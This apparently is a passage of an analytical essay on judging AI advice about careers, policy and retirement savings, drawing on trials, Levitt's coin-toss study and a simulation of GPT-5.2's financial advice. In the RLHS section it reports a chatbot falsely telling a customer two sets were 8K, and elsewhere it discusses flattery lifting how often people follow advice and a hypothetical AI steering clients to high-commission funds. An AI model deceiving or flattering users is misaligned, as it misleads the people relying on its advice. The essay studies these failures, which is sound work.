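A broader test was less favourable. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* compares the index with the results of nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers suggest this was partly because of missing surrogates. They propose treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That may be sensible for programmes like those nine, but it would have been disastrous for the drugs in CAST, which did harm through a route the surrogate missed. The researchers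 also found no sign that the index was less biased when it predicted outcomes more accurately in the older data. A company that advertised how well its index predicted people's careers would therefore have given little evidence that the index could measure the effect of advice.

### What career and policy advice would need

For the accountant, useful early measures might include her pay, her hours, what she is learning and whether she is already looking for another job. To turn these into an index, researchers need records of people who answered the same questions early in a job and rated their working lives ten years later. Long-running annual surveys of the same people could supply records close to these.

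To validate the index, researchers need different, older data from randomised trials of career advice, or something similar, that followed people for the full ten years. Because such data include the treatment, early measures and late outcome for the same people, researchers can test Prentice's condition by checking whether the treatment still predicts the outcome among people with the same early measures. The California programme provides such data, but its participants were looking for any job, and an index that works for them may not work for an accountant choosing between two good jobs.

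New accountants are also hard to compare with earlier ones, because anyone whose ten-year outcome is known today started the job in 2016 or earlier. If AI is changing what accountants do, a good first year may no longer predict the same later outcomes.

People may also consult an AI adviser for years, whereas a training course ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier surrogate methods were designed to estimate the long-term effects of short treatments. Long use can have effects that a first-year measure would miss. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths during colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study simply compared rates before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. But a person who asks an AI about every career decision could lose judgement in a similar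 way.

Policy advice is somewhat easier to check because governments and researchers have run more long trials. If an AI recommends smaller school classes, test scores are an obvious early proxy for the pupils' adult earnings. But Athey and colleagues note that smaller classes may also raise earnings through social and other skills that tests don't fully capture. An evaluator would want to combine test scores with measures such as attendance and behaviour, then check the resulting index against old class-size experiments whose pupils are now adults.

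Technology companies already validate proxies in this way for outcomes that arrive quickly. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe a score that Meta uses to predict whether a change to its AI assistant will increase engagement over the next seven days. They fixed the formula in advance and tested its predictions against 113 later comparisons from eight randomised experiments. The score never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction, while the raw score it was based on did so 31 times. But engagement is a poor target for advice, since someone who gets a bad answer may come back to ask again. A company could use the same procedure with a target closer to the user's interests, such as whether people who asked about a job offer were glad of their choice six months later, but it would have to wait that long for the results of each experiment.

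## Personal advice and what people say afterwards

A simpler way to judge advice about someone's own life is to ask them later whether it helped. Their answer is a retrospective judgement of whether the advice or the decision was good. This takes one survey question and lets each person apply their own idea of a good result, which an index of pay and job satisfaction doesn't fully allow. In a large 2025 trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, people who received AI advice on their personal problems later rated it well. A control group rated AI advice about their hobbies equally well.

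### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports on a study of 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. In July 2025 each person picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that part of their life, such as whether they were overdue for a promotion. Everyone then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 2,046 of them to discuss a personal problem and the other 256 to discuss a hobby or interest.

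In the larger group, the researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. Some versions stressed safety, some asked for specific actions, and some included the person's survey answers and background. A second AI model screened every reply for harmful advice and had the chatbot replace anything it flagged. The researchers later judged that only 0.09% of the replies were potentially harmful.

Participants filled in well-being questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. In the last survey, which about 95% completed, they also said whether they had followed the advice and whether it had made them feel better. In the personal-advice group, 75.6% said they had followed it.

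If a company had run this study without the hobby group, it could truthfully announce that three-quarters of its users had acted on the advice. It could add that, compared with users who had not, those users rated the advice's value 1.00 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.91 to 1.08) and their well-being had improved more. Most people would take that as a good track record.

In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and they rated it 0.98 points higher (0.76 to 1.19) than those who hadn't. Their well-being had also improved more than that of people who ignored the advice, by a margin at least as large as in the personal-advice group. People therefore judged advice about a serious problem no more favourably than advice about a hobby.

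Several things could produce a one-point gap even if the advice was useless:

- The survey asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Someone who had followed none of it had little reason to agree.
- People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.
- Some people tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, and they would report both following the advice and benefiting from it.
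- Acting on almost any plan may lift someone's mood. That would be a real benefit, but mediocre advice could provide it too.

Luettgau and colleagues mention versions of the last three and warn against concluding that following the advice caused the improvement.

### How much benefit the trial could have missed

The randomised comparison is much more informative than the ratings. It is also fairly close to Raz's test, because everyone had picked a part of their life to think about but only one group discussed it with the AI. The hobby group presumably dealt with their problems in their own way.

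Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), in units of roughly one standard deviation. The trial therefore rules out all but a tiny average benefit over the hobby conversation, though a few people could still have benefited a lot. If the advice raised well-being by 0.4 for one person in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.04, the upper end of the interval.

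The study has other limits. It had no group that went without a conversation, so a chat about hobbies might have helped people as much as the advice did. But well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level by the follow-up, which makes this less likely. Participants had only one session, and the model, from May 2024, was far weaker than those of late 2026. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have done what they were going to do anyway.

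The short follow-up is probably the most serious limitation for career advice. An accountant who resigned the day after the conversation might still be working out her notice three weeks later.

Newer systems might do better. When the chatbot had a person's background and survey answers, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher (0.01 to 0.08). This only brought them level with the hobby group. But a system that remembers months of conversations has far more information about its user than GPT-4o had here, so the trial is worth repeating with such a system.

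### Advice that reads well

Many studies of AI advice ask people to rate the advice after reading it, and don't follow up later. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared language models' answers to online requests for advice with the top-voted answers on the discussion site Reddit. The experts ranked the models' answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

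Experts rate the advice of the model used in the British trial highly, but its users still ended up no better off than people who had talked about their hobbies. These results are compatible because a reader can tell whether an answer is sensible and kind, but rating its "effectiveness" means guessing what will happen when someone tries it.

Experts also differ in their guesses about which advice is harmful. To build their screening tool, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade thousands of pieces of advice for harm. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the topic, about as poor as that of the physicians who rated Kenyan clinic notes.

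Whether people follow advice is no better a sign of its quality. In the trial, more than 60% followed the advice even when an AI grader classed it as high-stakes. An exploratory analysis also found that people were more likely to follow a chatbot that flattered them or sought their approval. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause, but a company that counted advice as successful whenever people followed it could end up rewarding flattery.

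### Why later verdicts mislead

People who judge advice after they know the result have the advantage of having lived with the advice, but their judgments have their own biases.

One is outcome bias. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions to people, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and stated the risks. People judged the same decision more favorably when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions.

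This bias can favour the wrong adviser. Suppose a cautious adviser recommends jobs with a 90% chance of a 1-point gain in wellbeing and a 10% chance of a 1-point loss, for an average gain of 0.8. A bolder adviser recommends jobs with a 60% chance of a 4-point gain and a 40% chance of a 1-point loss, for an average gain of 2. If people give 5 stars when their lives improve and 2 when they get worse, the cautious adviser averages 4.7 stars and the bolder one 3.8. A company that trained an AI on these ratings would teach it to recommend jobs that do less good on average.

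Hindsight bias, which also distorts people's memories of their own forecasts, makes this worse. If the accountant's new employer goes bankrupt, the warning signs will seem obvious, and she may blame the AI for missing something nobody could have foreseen.

People also like to think that they chose well. This makes their verdicts more favourable, which can partly offset outcome bias after a bad result but adds to it after a good one. The accountant can only compare her new job with an imagined version of the old one, and she can imagine the old one as dull enough to justify leaving.

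### Ratings given after the facts are in

Later verdicts can still be much better than immediate ones. The clearest evidence comes from research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. People usually give those ratings at the end of a conversation, before they know how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. In the paper, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer who needed an 8K television that two sets had that resolution, when none did.

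Their alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After each conversation, a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs. In training, another language model plays the customer and gives its rating only after this simulation. The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who had to find a product with a particular feature in an imaginary shop. People rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase had the feature.

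| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

Decisions were scored −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. The immediate ratings hardly differed, although one chatbot's customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. It was easy to identify the better chatbot from the later ratings.

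The later ratings were reliable because buyers had learned a plain fact they previously lacked, and their goal had stayed the same. They were also spending imaginary money, so they had little reason to defend a bad purchase. By contrast, no one tells the accountant whether her new job was the right one, her goals may shift, and she has a strong motive to think she chose well.

Simulation could spare developers a ten-year wait for career outcomes, but its value would depend on how accurate the simulator is. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, as long as what the chatbot says cannot change the simulated outcome. This is an advantage over RLHF. But if simulated small companies almost never go bankrupt, the chatbot will learn to recommend small companies too often. The method may well produce a better adviser, but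 someone would still have to check its advice against real people's outcomes.

### A coin toss for major decisions

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website that the economist Steven Levitt opened in January 2013 for people who could not make up their minds. Visitors chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", said how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. Over about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job.

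Because the coin was random, people who got heads were on average the same as people who got tails, apart from what it told them. If the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do, then

effect of the change = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Many people ignored the coin. On decisions that independent raters had labelled important, about 11 more people in 100 had made the change by six months among those who got heads than among those who got tails. Levitt's estimates imply that the heads group as a whole was about 0.24 points happier than the tails group, on a scale that an earlier version of *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) gives as 1 to 10. If the 11 people whom the coin swayed account for all of that difference, they gained an average of 0.24 / 0.112, or about 2.2 points.

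| Decision | Swayed by the coin at six months | Effect on happiness after two months | Effect on happiness after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 in 100 | +0.6 (−0.4 to 1.5) | +2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) |
| Quitting a job | 7 in 100 | +0.9 (−2.6 to 4.4) | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) |
| Ending a relationship | 16 in 100 | +0.6 (−1.0 to 2.2) | +2.7 (0.2 to 5.2) |
| Less important decisions | 30 in 100 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.2) | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |

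The intervals are at the 95% level and based on Levitt's standard errors. If undecided people were judging their options correctly, those who changed should have ended up about as happy as those who didn't. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. In the publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he recommends choosing the change whenever you cannot decide.

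For important decisions, the gain was clear only after six months. If that pattern is real, a follow-up after two or three weeks, like the one in the British trial, would miss most of the benefit of good advice to leave a job.

### Happier, or only surer

Levitt also asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision, so their judgements can be compared with changes in their happiness. For less important decisions, such as whether to diet or get a tattoo, making the change had no measurable effect on happiness, but it raised people's belief that they had decided correctly by 0.29, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Across all the decisions, the correlation between being happy and thinking one had decided correctly was only 0.18.

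One explanation is that people who have gone to the trouble of changing something want to believe it was worthwhile. Another is that the verdict reflects something other than happiness, since a diet can be right for someone's health without making them happier. The data are consistent with both explanations.

People told to make a change would judge their choices more favourably than people told to stay put, even on questions where changing made nobody measurably happier. A company that judged its AI by asking users whether they had made the right choice would therefore favour advice to change.

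### Small nudges and missing replies

Levitt's participants were mostly young, male and highly educated. Many were fans of his podcast and books, and all were willing to consider settling a serious question with a coin. Such an unusual sample makes it hard to say how other people would respond, but it does not bias the comparison between heads and tails.

Missing answers could make the comparison between heads and tails unfair. Levitt received 8,159 surveys at six months, a little over a third of the number of tosses, partly because data collection ended before some surveys were due. Many kinds of dropout do not bias the comparison. For example, if happy people are more likely to reply, the averages for both heads and tails rise.

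Dropout could bias the estimate if it depends on the coin flip. Suppose some people quit their jobs because the coin came up heads, regretted it, and stopped answering Levitt's emails. If their absence made the heads group look 0.1 points happier than it was, dividing by 0.112 would increase the error to 0.9 points.

Levitt also considered whether people who obeyed the coin might be more willing to reply, which would make the coin's influence look too large. The estimate would then also include some of the ordinary difference in happiness between people who make changes and people who don't. But that difference was only about 1 point, so including it should normally pull an estimate of 2.2 points down.

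Participants may also have told Levitt what he wanted to hear. As a check, he invited them to name a friend or relative whom he could survey separately, and about 30% did. But he asked these friends and relatives only how happy the participant was, and he writes that he regrets not also asking whether the decision had been right.

Levitt concludes that strong bias in the happiness estimates is unlikely. The direction of the result seems believable, but the sizes of the estimated gains probably are not. A gain of 2.2 points is nearly a standard deviation, which is a lot for one decision to produce among people who could hardly choose between their options. The estimate for quitting a job is even less reliable, because it implies a 5-point gain among the 7 people in 100 whose decision the coin toss changed. The study gives the accountant a modest reason to lean towards leaving if she really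 is undecided.

### Using the coin to test an adviser

Levitt tested the effect of making a change, not the quality of anyone's advice, but researchers could adapt his method to test an AI. Undecided people would describe their choice to the AI, which would record the option it would recommend without showing them. A coin toss would then determine whether the AI encouraged them to take that option or the other one, and participants would have to agree to this in advance. If the people encouraged to take the recommended option were happier six months later than the rest, that would be good evidence that the AI's recommendations were better than the alternatives.

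The number of people a study needs depends heavily on how strongly the encouragement sways them. Suppose the AI's picks make people happier by half a point on average, and happiness has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is about what Levitt's figures imply. If the encouragement sways 11 people in 100, as his coin did, the study needs about 65,000 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it sways 30 in 100, the study needs about 8,700. Chatbots are probably more persuasive than coins, so 8,700 may be realistic.

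The AI should also have to do better than Levitt's rule. If undecided people gain from change on average, an AI that always favoured change would pass this test without knowing anything about the individuals who asked. The cases that matter are those where it advises against change, because its advice differs from the rule only in those cases.

### When a choice changes what someone values

All these measures assume that people want roughly the same things when they judge a decision as when they made it. Some choices change what people want, and having a child is the standard example. Users of Levitt's site tossed 415 coins on whether to have a child, but a child conceived after the toss would not normally have been born by the last survey.

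The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot make such choices in the usual way, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Someone who has never been a parent cannot know what it will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about most, so they cannot put a value on the outcome in advance. If Paul is right, an AI's estimate that someone would be happier as a parent does not give them what they need to decide.

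In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) replies that a woman can decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what other people say about the value of the experience, even if she cannot imagine it herself. This seems broadly right, and an AI system could draw on far more such testimony than anyone hears from friends. But Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because being glad that their children exist biases what they say. Parents' testimony about sleep, money or loneliness is less open to this objection than their overall verdict.

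Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when a person may infer that they should do something from the fact that they will later be glad they did it. People commonly reason this way, and it often works. For example, someone choosing between finishing a paper and seeing a film may expect to be glad the next day if they stay in and finish the paper, which is a good sign that they should.

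But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness will be reasonable and will not rest on any mistake. Harman still thinks she should wait, because her life would go much better if she did. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too.

Harman explains that what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and the girl does not yet love either child. She makes the same argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. They will probably love the person their child becomes and not wish for a different one, but this does not show that declining the implant was right. Many deaf people would reject Harman's further claim that hearing is better for the child, but her point about gladness does not depend on that claim.

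Careers can have a milder version of this problem. In the invented example below, the old job scores 8 out of 10 for pay and 4 for independence, and the new one scores 5 and 8. The accountant now gives pay 70% of the weight, but after a few years in a small company she would give that 70% to independence.

| | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her present values | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Judged by the values she would have after moving | 5.2 | 7.1 |

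If she stays, she keeps her present values and is glad she stayed, but she would also be glad if she left. An adviser that chose between the two jobs by coin toss would therefore get her approval either way, and would have a perfect record after a thousand clients like her.

One reply is to ask in which future she would be more glad, which here favours the new job by 7.1 to 6.8. But strength of feeling is a poor guide when love produces it, as Harman shows with the example of a mother of four who can barely cope. If the mother has a fifth child, the whole family will be worse off, yet she will be more intensely glad of the child than she would ever have been of deciding against having one.

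A better reply is that most decisions are not like this. Harman herself holds that expecting to be glad of a choice is normally a good reason to think it is right, unless something specific undermines that reason, such as misleading evidence, attachment to a particular person, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Her example of good reasoning includes a choice between a highly paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a more modest one that leaves time for family. Someone who expects to be glad of the second job is probably noticing something that already matters to them.

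The accountant could check which kind of case hers is by writing down, before she decides, how much pay, independence and free time matter to her. Later she could judge the job both by that list and by her values at that time. If the job does well on both, her approval is reasonable evidence that the advice was good. If it does well only by her new values, she has to decide which set should count, and asking more people whose values changed in the same way won't settle that.

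## Lifetime financial advice tested in simulation

Retirement savings advice given to a 30-year-old can't be fully tested until she is about 80. But economists have a detailed theory of what savers are trying to achieve and decades of data on wages and markets, so researchers can simulate those fifty years. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues did this in *AI Financial Advice* (2026) with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Following the advice would bring most people closer to what the theory recommends, although it dealt poorly with job loss and retirement.

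### What a good plan looks like

The theory takes the form of a life-cycle model. A simulated saver starts work at 22 with no wealth, retires at 65 and can live to 89. Each year has three steps:

1. She receives her income. Her wage follows a typical path for her age, plus random shocks, some brief and some lasting. She may also lose her job, which leaves her on unemployment benefits and lowers her later wages.
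2. She decides how much to spend and how to divide her savings. A safe bond pays 2% a year after inflation. A diversified stock fund pays 6.4 points more on average but swings widely, with a standard deviation of 20%. She can also buy individual stocks or assets such as gold and cryptocurrency.
3. Chance determines her investment returns, her next wage and whether she survives.

The best plan maximises her expected lifetime utility. If c is her spending in year t, this is

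E[Σ βᵗ × u(c)], where u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

and the sum covers the years she is alive. β is her patience, and a value below 1 means that she cares less about later years. γ is her dislike of risk. An extra $1,000 adds more utility in a lean year than in a rich one, so she does best to keep her spending fairly steady. To find the plan, economists work backwards. In the last possible year she should spend everything, which shows what each amount of savings is worth to her the year before, and so on back to age 22.

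A two-year version shows the reasoning. Suppose the accountant joins the small company and it fails. She has $40,000 in savings and will get $30,000 in benefits this year. Next year she has an 80% chance of earning $60,000 and a 20% chance of another $30,000 in benefits. Savings earn nothing, β is 1 and γ is 2, so u(c) = −1/c. The last column gives the steady yearly spending that would be equally good for her.

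| Spending this year | Next year, if she finds work | Next year, if not | Equally good steady spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 | $45,300 |
| $45,000 | $85,000 | $55,000 | $56,700 |
| $60,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 | $60,400 |
| $70,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $58,300 |

Spending about $60,000 is best for her. If she were certain to find work, she would spend $65,000, so the risk of not finding it lowers her best spending by about $5,000. Advice to live on her benefits alone would be as bad for her as losing $15,000 a year, and an evaluator can calculate that without waiting to see whether she finds a job.

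### From a typed question to a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults, broadly matched to the population, to write to a chatbot about their finances, and kept 952 sets of requests. Each person described their situation and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The requests were short, and only about a third of the descriptions mentioned a dollar amount.

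The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's finances. A smaller AI, GPT-5 Mini, converted the written answer into dollar amounts, and the simulation applied them and advanced one year.

GPT-5 Mini can make mistakes when converting the advice into dollar amounts. In the paper's example, a 26-year-old with take-home pay of $62,223 wants to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested investing 15–25% of gross pay and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account called "FUN". GPT-5 Mini recorded $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for bonds. The $5,400 is exactly twelve months at $450, the midpoint of the suggested "FUN" range, so GPT-5 Mini seems to have recorded spending money as savings. (It could also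 be the emergency fund top-up that GPT-5.2 recommended, though that would have come to $5,396.) Mistakes like this would overstate how much GPT-5.2 advises people to save. They probably don't explain the main results, because the patterns were similar when GPT-5.2 gave the dollar amounts itself.

### Where the advice agreed with the theory

A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000. In the simulation, virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30, and nearly everyone owned stocks. They held an average of about 65% of their wealth in stocks, almost all through diversified funds, and that share declined after age 45, as the theory recommends.

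These gains come from following the advice every year from age 22, which few people will do. Choukhmane and colleagues also applied one year's advice to the respondents' actual finances. Stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average share in stocks rose by about 5 points. These figures are a better guide to what someone asking a chatbot today would get from it in the first year.

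### Where it fell short

When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half. Following GPT-5.2's advice, they cut their spending by about as much, even though they had plenty of savings. Under the life-cycle model, their spending would barely have fallen. This result is close to the first row of the accountant's table.

The advice was also too cautious in retirement. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of wealth, the rate in a popular rule of thumb. Under the life-cycle model, almost nobody would withdraw so little, because the model assumes that savers place no value on money left at death.

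GPT-5.2 rarely advised people to rebalance. Suppose someone wants 60% of a $100,000 portfolio in stocks, and stocks then fall by 30%. The portfolio is now worth $82,000, with 51% in stocks, and getting back to 60% means moving about $7,000 from bonds to stocks. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings, so their portfolios drifted almost one for one with the market. Real households undo about half of this drift.

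The researchers also worked out which values of β and γ best reproduce the advice. The risk aversion, γ, was an ordinary 5.3, but β was 1.034. A person with that β would care nearly four times as much about a year at 70 as about a year at 30, which hardly anyone does. GPT-5.2 may set high targets because people tend to miss them. That might be sensible for the average user, but it would be bad for anyone who followed the advice exactly.

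Results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so these weaknesses aren't limited to one system. Stronger models have appeared since.

### How the wording changed the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote an "academic" request, which listed all of a person's finances and asked for advice based on life-cycle planning. It lowered β to 0.99 and softened the spending cuts after job loss, but portfolios drifted as much as before. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell from 98.1% to 8.8%.

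This is some evidence that better questions get better answers. But the academic request also stated that the person was single, had no dependents and did not care about wealth after death. Those are largely the life-cycle model's own assumptions, so some of the improvement came from telling GPT-5.2 what the benchmark would reward.

Ordinary requests written by women led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than those written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended putting less in stocks. To find out why, the researchers took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In a single year, the combined effect on the recommended share in stock funds was 1.50 percentage points, of which 0.96 came from what women wrote and 0.54 from the label alone. Labels for race made no measurable difference.

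The life-cycle model cannot show whether the women got worse advice, because it scores plans by expected utility, and someone who dislikes risk is right to accept less wealth for more safety. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports Choukhmane's view that no accepted framework exists for how advice should vary with demographics. An AI that assumes women want less risk should at least tell them, so that they can correct the assumption.

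In any one year, chance affects the recommended share in stocks more than the label does. When the researchers sent the same request five times, that share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Nearly all real advice is hard to judge because we can't see what would have happened under different advice, and because luck affects the outcome. A simulation can put the same person through the same layoffs and market crashes under two different advisers, so we can compare the results, as in the copied strategy games. Averaging over many simulated lives then removes most of the luck.

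A drawback of this method is that its results depend on the theory being right about what people want. A retiree who hopes to help a grandchild buy a house, or who fears a long stay in a nursing home, has a good reason to withdraw less than 4%, and the life-cycle model doesn't include medical bills. GPT-5.2's caution in retirement is therefore a mistake for some people and good advice for others, and people's requests rarely said whether they wanted to leave money to heirs.

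The model also has to be right about the world. Its stock returns come from American data for 1925 to 2006. For someone living off savings alone, a standard formula gives the best share in stocks as the extra return on stocks divided by γ times the variance. With γ at 5.3, that is

0.064 / (5.3 × 0.2²) = 30%

If stocks beat bonds by only 3 percentage points a year from now on, the best share to hold in stocks is 14%. An AI that recommended 14% today would look much too cautious by this benchmark, and it could take decades to find out that the advice was right.

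For people aged 25 to 45, GPT-5.2 recommended putting less money in stocks than the life-cycle model used as the benchmark does. But that model assumes that wages don't fall when the stock market does, and that owning stocks involves no fixed costs. Economists who drop those assumptions find that young people should hold less in stocks, so GPT-5.2's apparent error may be an error in the benchmark.

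Agreement with the benchmark is also weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-5.2 has presumably read a lot of economics and personal finance. In Blumberg (2026), *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, de Silva suggests that its bias towards saving may come from reading so many complaints that people save too little. If the textbook is wrong, an AI that learned from it will probably repeat the mistake and still score well. Goldman's point about experts applies here too, since a second opinion adds little if it would have agreed with the first even if the first were wrong.

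The failures are more informative than the successes. GPT-5.2 told people with ample savings to halve their spending, even though the theory is also in the textbooks, and it is hard to think of a common goal that this advice would serve.

### Checking only that choices fit together

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a particular goal can instead test just whether an AI's choices are consistent with some goal. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains how to do this without outcomes or expert labels. The evaluator invents a set of choices, records what the AI picks, and looks for contradictions.

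Suppose an AI spends $100 a month for someone on dinners and concerts:

| | Dinner | Concert | The AI buys | Cost of the other month's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | $10 | $20 | 2 dinners, 4 concerts | $80 |
| June | $20 | $10 | 4 dinners, 2 concerts | $80 |

In May the AI could have bought June's combination and had $20 left over, so it seems to prefer May's. In June it could have bought May's and had $20 left over, so it seems to prefer June's. No stable preference for more dinners and concerts can produce both choices. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that if an evaluator finds no contradictions of this kind, including longer loops, some utility function fits every choice.

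The evaluator also measures the size of a contradiction. This one would disappear if the evaluator counted only alternatives costing less than 80% of the budget, so the AI scores 0.8 out of 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, a much older model, averaged above 0.997 on similar tests, though those involved only two goods at a time.

Financial advice also involves risk, so the AI's choices should fit a single set of probabilities as well as a single utility function. Andrews describes an exact test for this but knew of no one who had run it on a language model. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) takes a related approach in medicine. It asks a model both how likely a patient is to have a condition and what to do about it, then checks whether any rational decision maker could hold those beliefs and make those choices. (Checking whether probabilities are consistent with each other is a separate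 test.)

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences shifted when the options were reordered or a plainly worse one was added. These shifts could change the choice when two options were nearly tied. All twelve models were risk-averse, to degrees that varied between companies. Buchanan and Foster also retrained one model to have whatever level of risk aversion they chose.

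That last result shows the limit of coherence as a proxy for good advice. Two versions of an AI could both be coherent and give the same client very different portfolios, at most one of which would suit her. An AI that always recommended the fund paying its maker the highest commission would also be coherent. Andrews notes more generally that an AI can pass every coherence test while having terrible beliefs and goals.

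An AI's choices may not reveal whether its attitude to risk or its beliefs are at fault. If it keeps steering people away from stocks, it may be very averse to risk or it may expect a crash. Helzner (2026) shows in *SEU Sensitivity* that an evaluator can distinguish these explanations by adding choices with known odds, such as a bet on a fair coin. An AI that takes reasonable coin bets but avoids stocks is probably pessimistic about the market, and an evaluator can compare that belief with the evidence.

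### Other advice with an accepted model

A benchmark like the life-cycle model needs broad agreement on the goal and good data on the risks, and few kinds of advice have both. Choukhmane and colleagues note that economists already use life-cycle models to study mortgages, student loans and retirement funds, so advice on these would be natural to test next. In medicine, researchers simulate patients' lives to compare screening schedules, and the same simulations could test an AI's advice on when to start screening. There is less agreement on the goal there, because people differ in how they weigh a longer life against false alarms and treatment.

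There are many models for testing policy advice, but less agreement about how to weigh the outcomes. Two economists who disagree about how much future generations should count can use the same climate model and recommend very different carbon taxes. An AI's recommendation would look right or wrong depending on which economist's weighting the evaluator used.

No accepted model covers the accountant's whole decision. Economists model job changes mostly through wages and the risk of unemployment, but she also wants to run something of her own. She could still use a life-cycle model for the financial part, such as how large a pay cut she can afford and how much to save before she resigns in case the company fails. If an AI's answers to those questions are far from the model's and the AI can't identify anything the model leaves out, she has a good reason not to follow its financial advice.

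## Forecasts to 2100 and scoring without an outcome

Some policy advice depends on forecasts that hardly any of today's policymakers will live to check. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing pandemics, or how strictly to regulate AI, needs to estimate how likely these are to kill a large share of humanity this century. Economists can test retirement advice against an accepted model, but nobody has such a model of the next 75 years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected long-term forecasts of this kind along with short-term ones, and by 2025 it could compare a few of the short-term forecasts with what had happened. The participants whose short-term forecasts had been most accurate so far were about as worried about the long term as the others.

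### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups, superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100, and could earn money by persuading each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

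| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The experts may have been more worried than most people in their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

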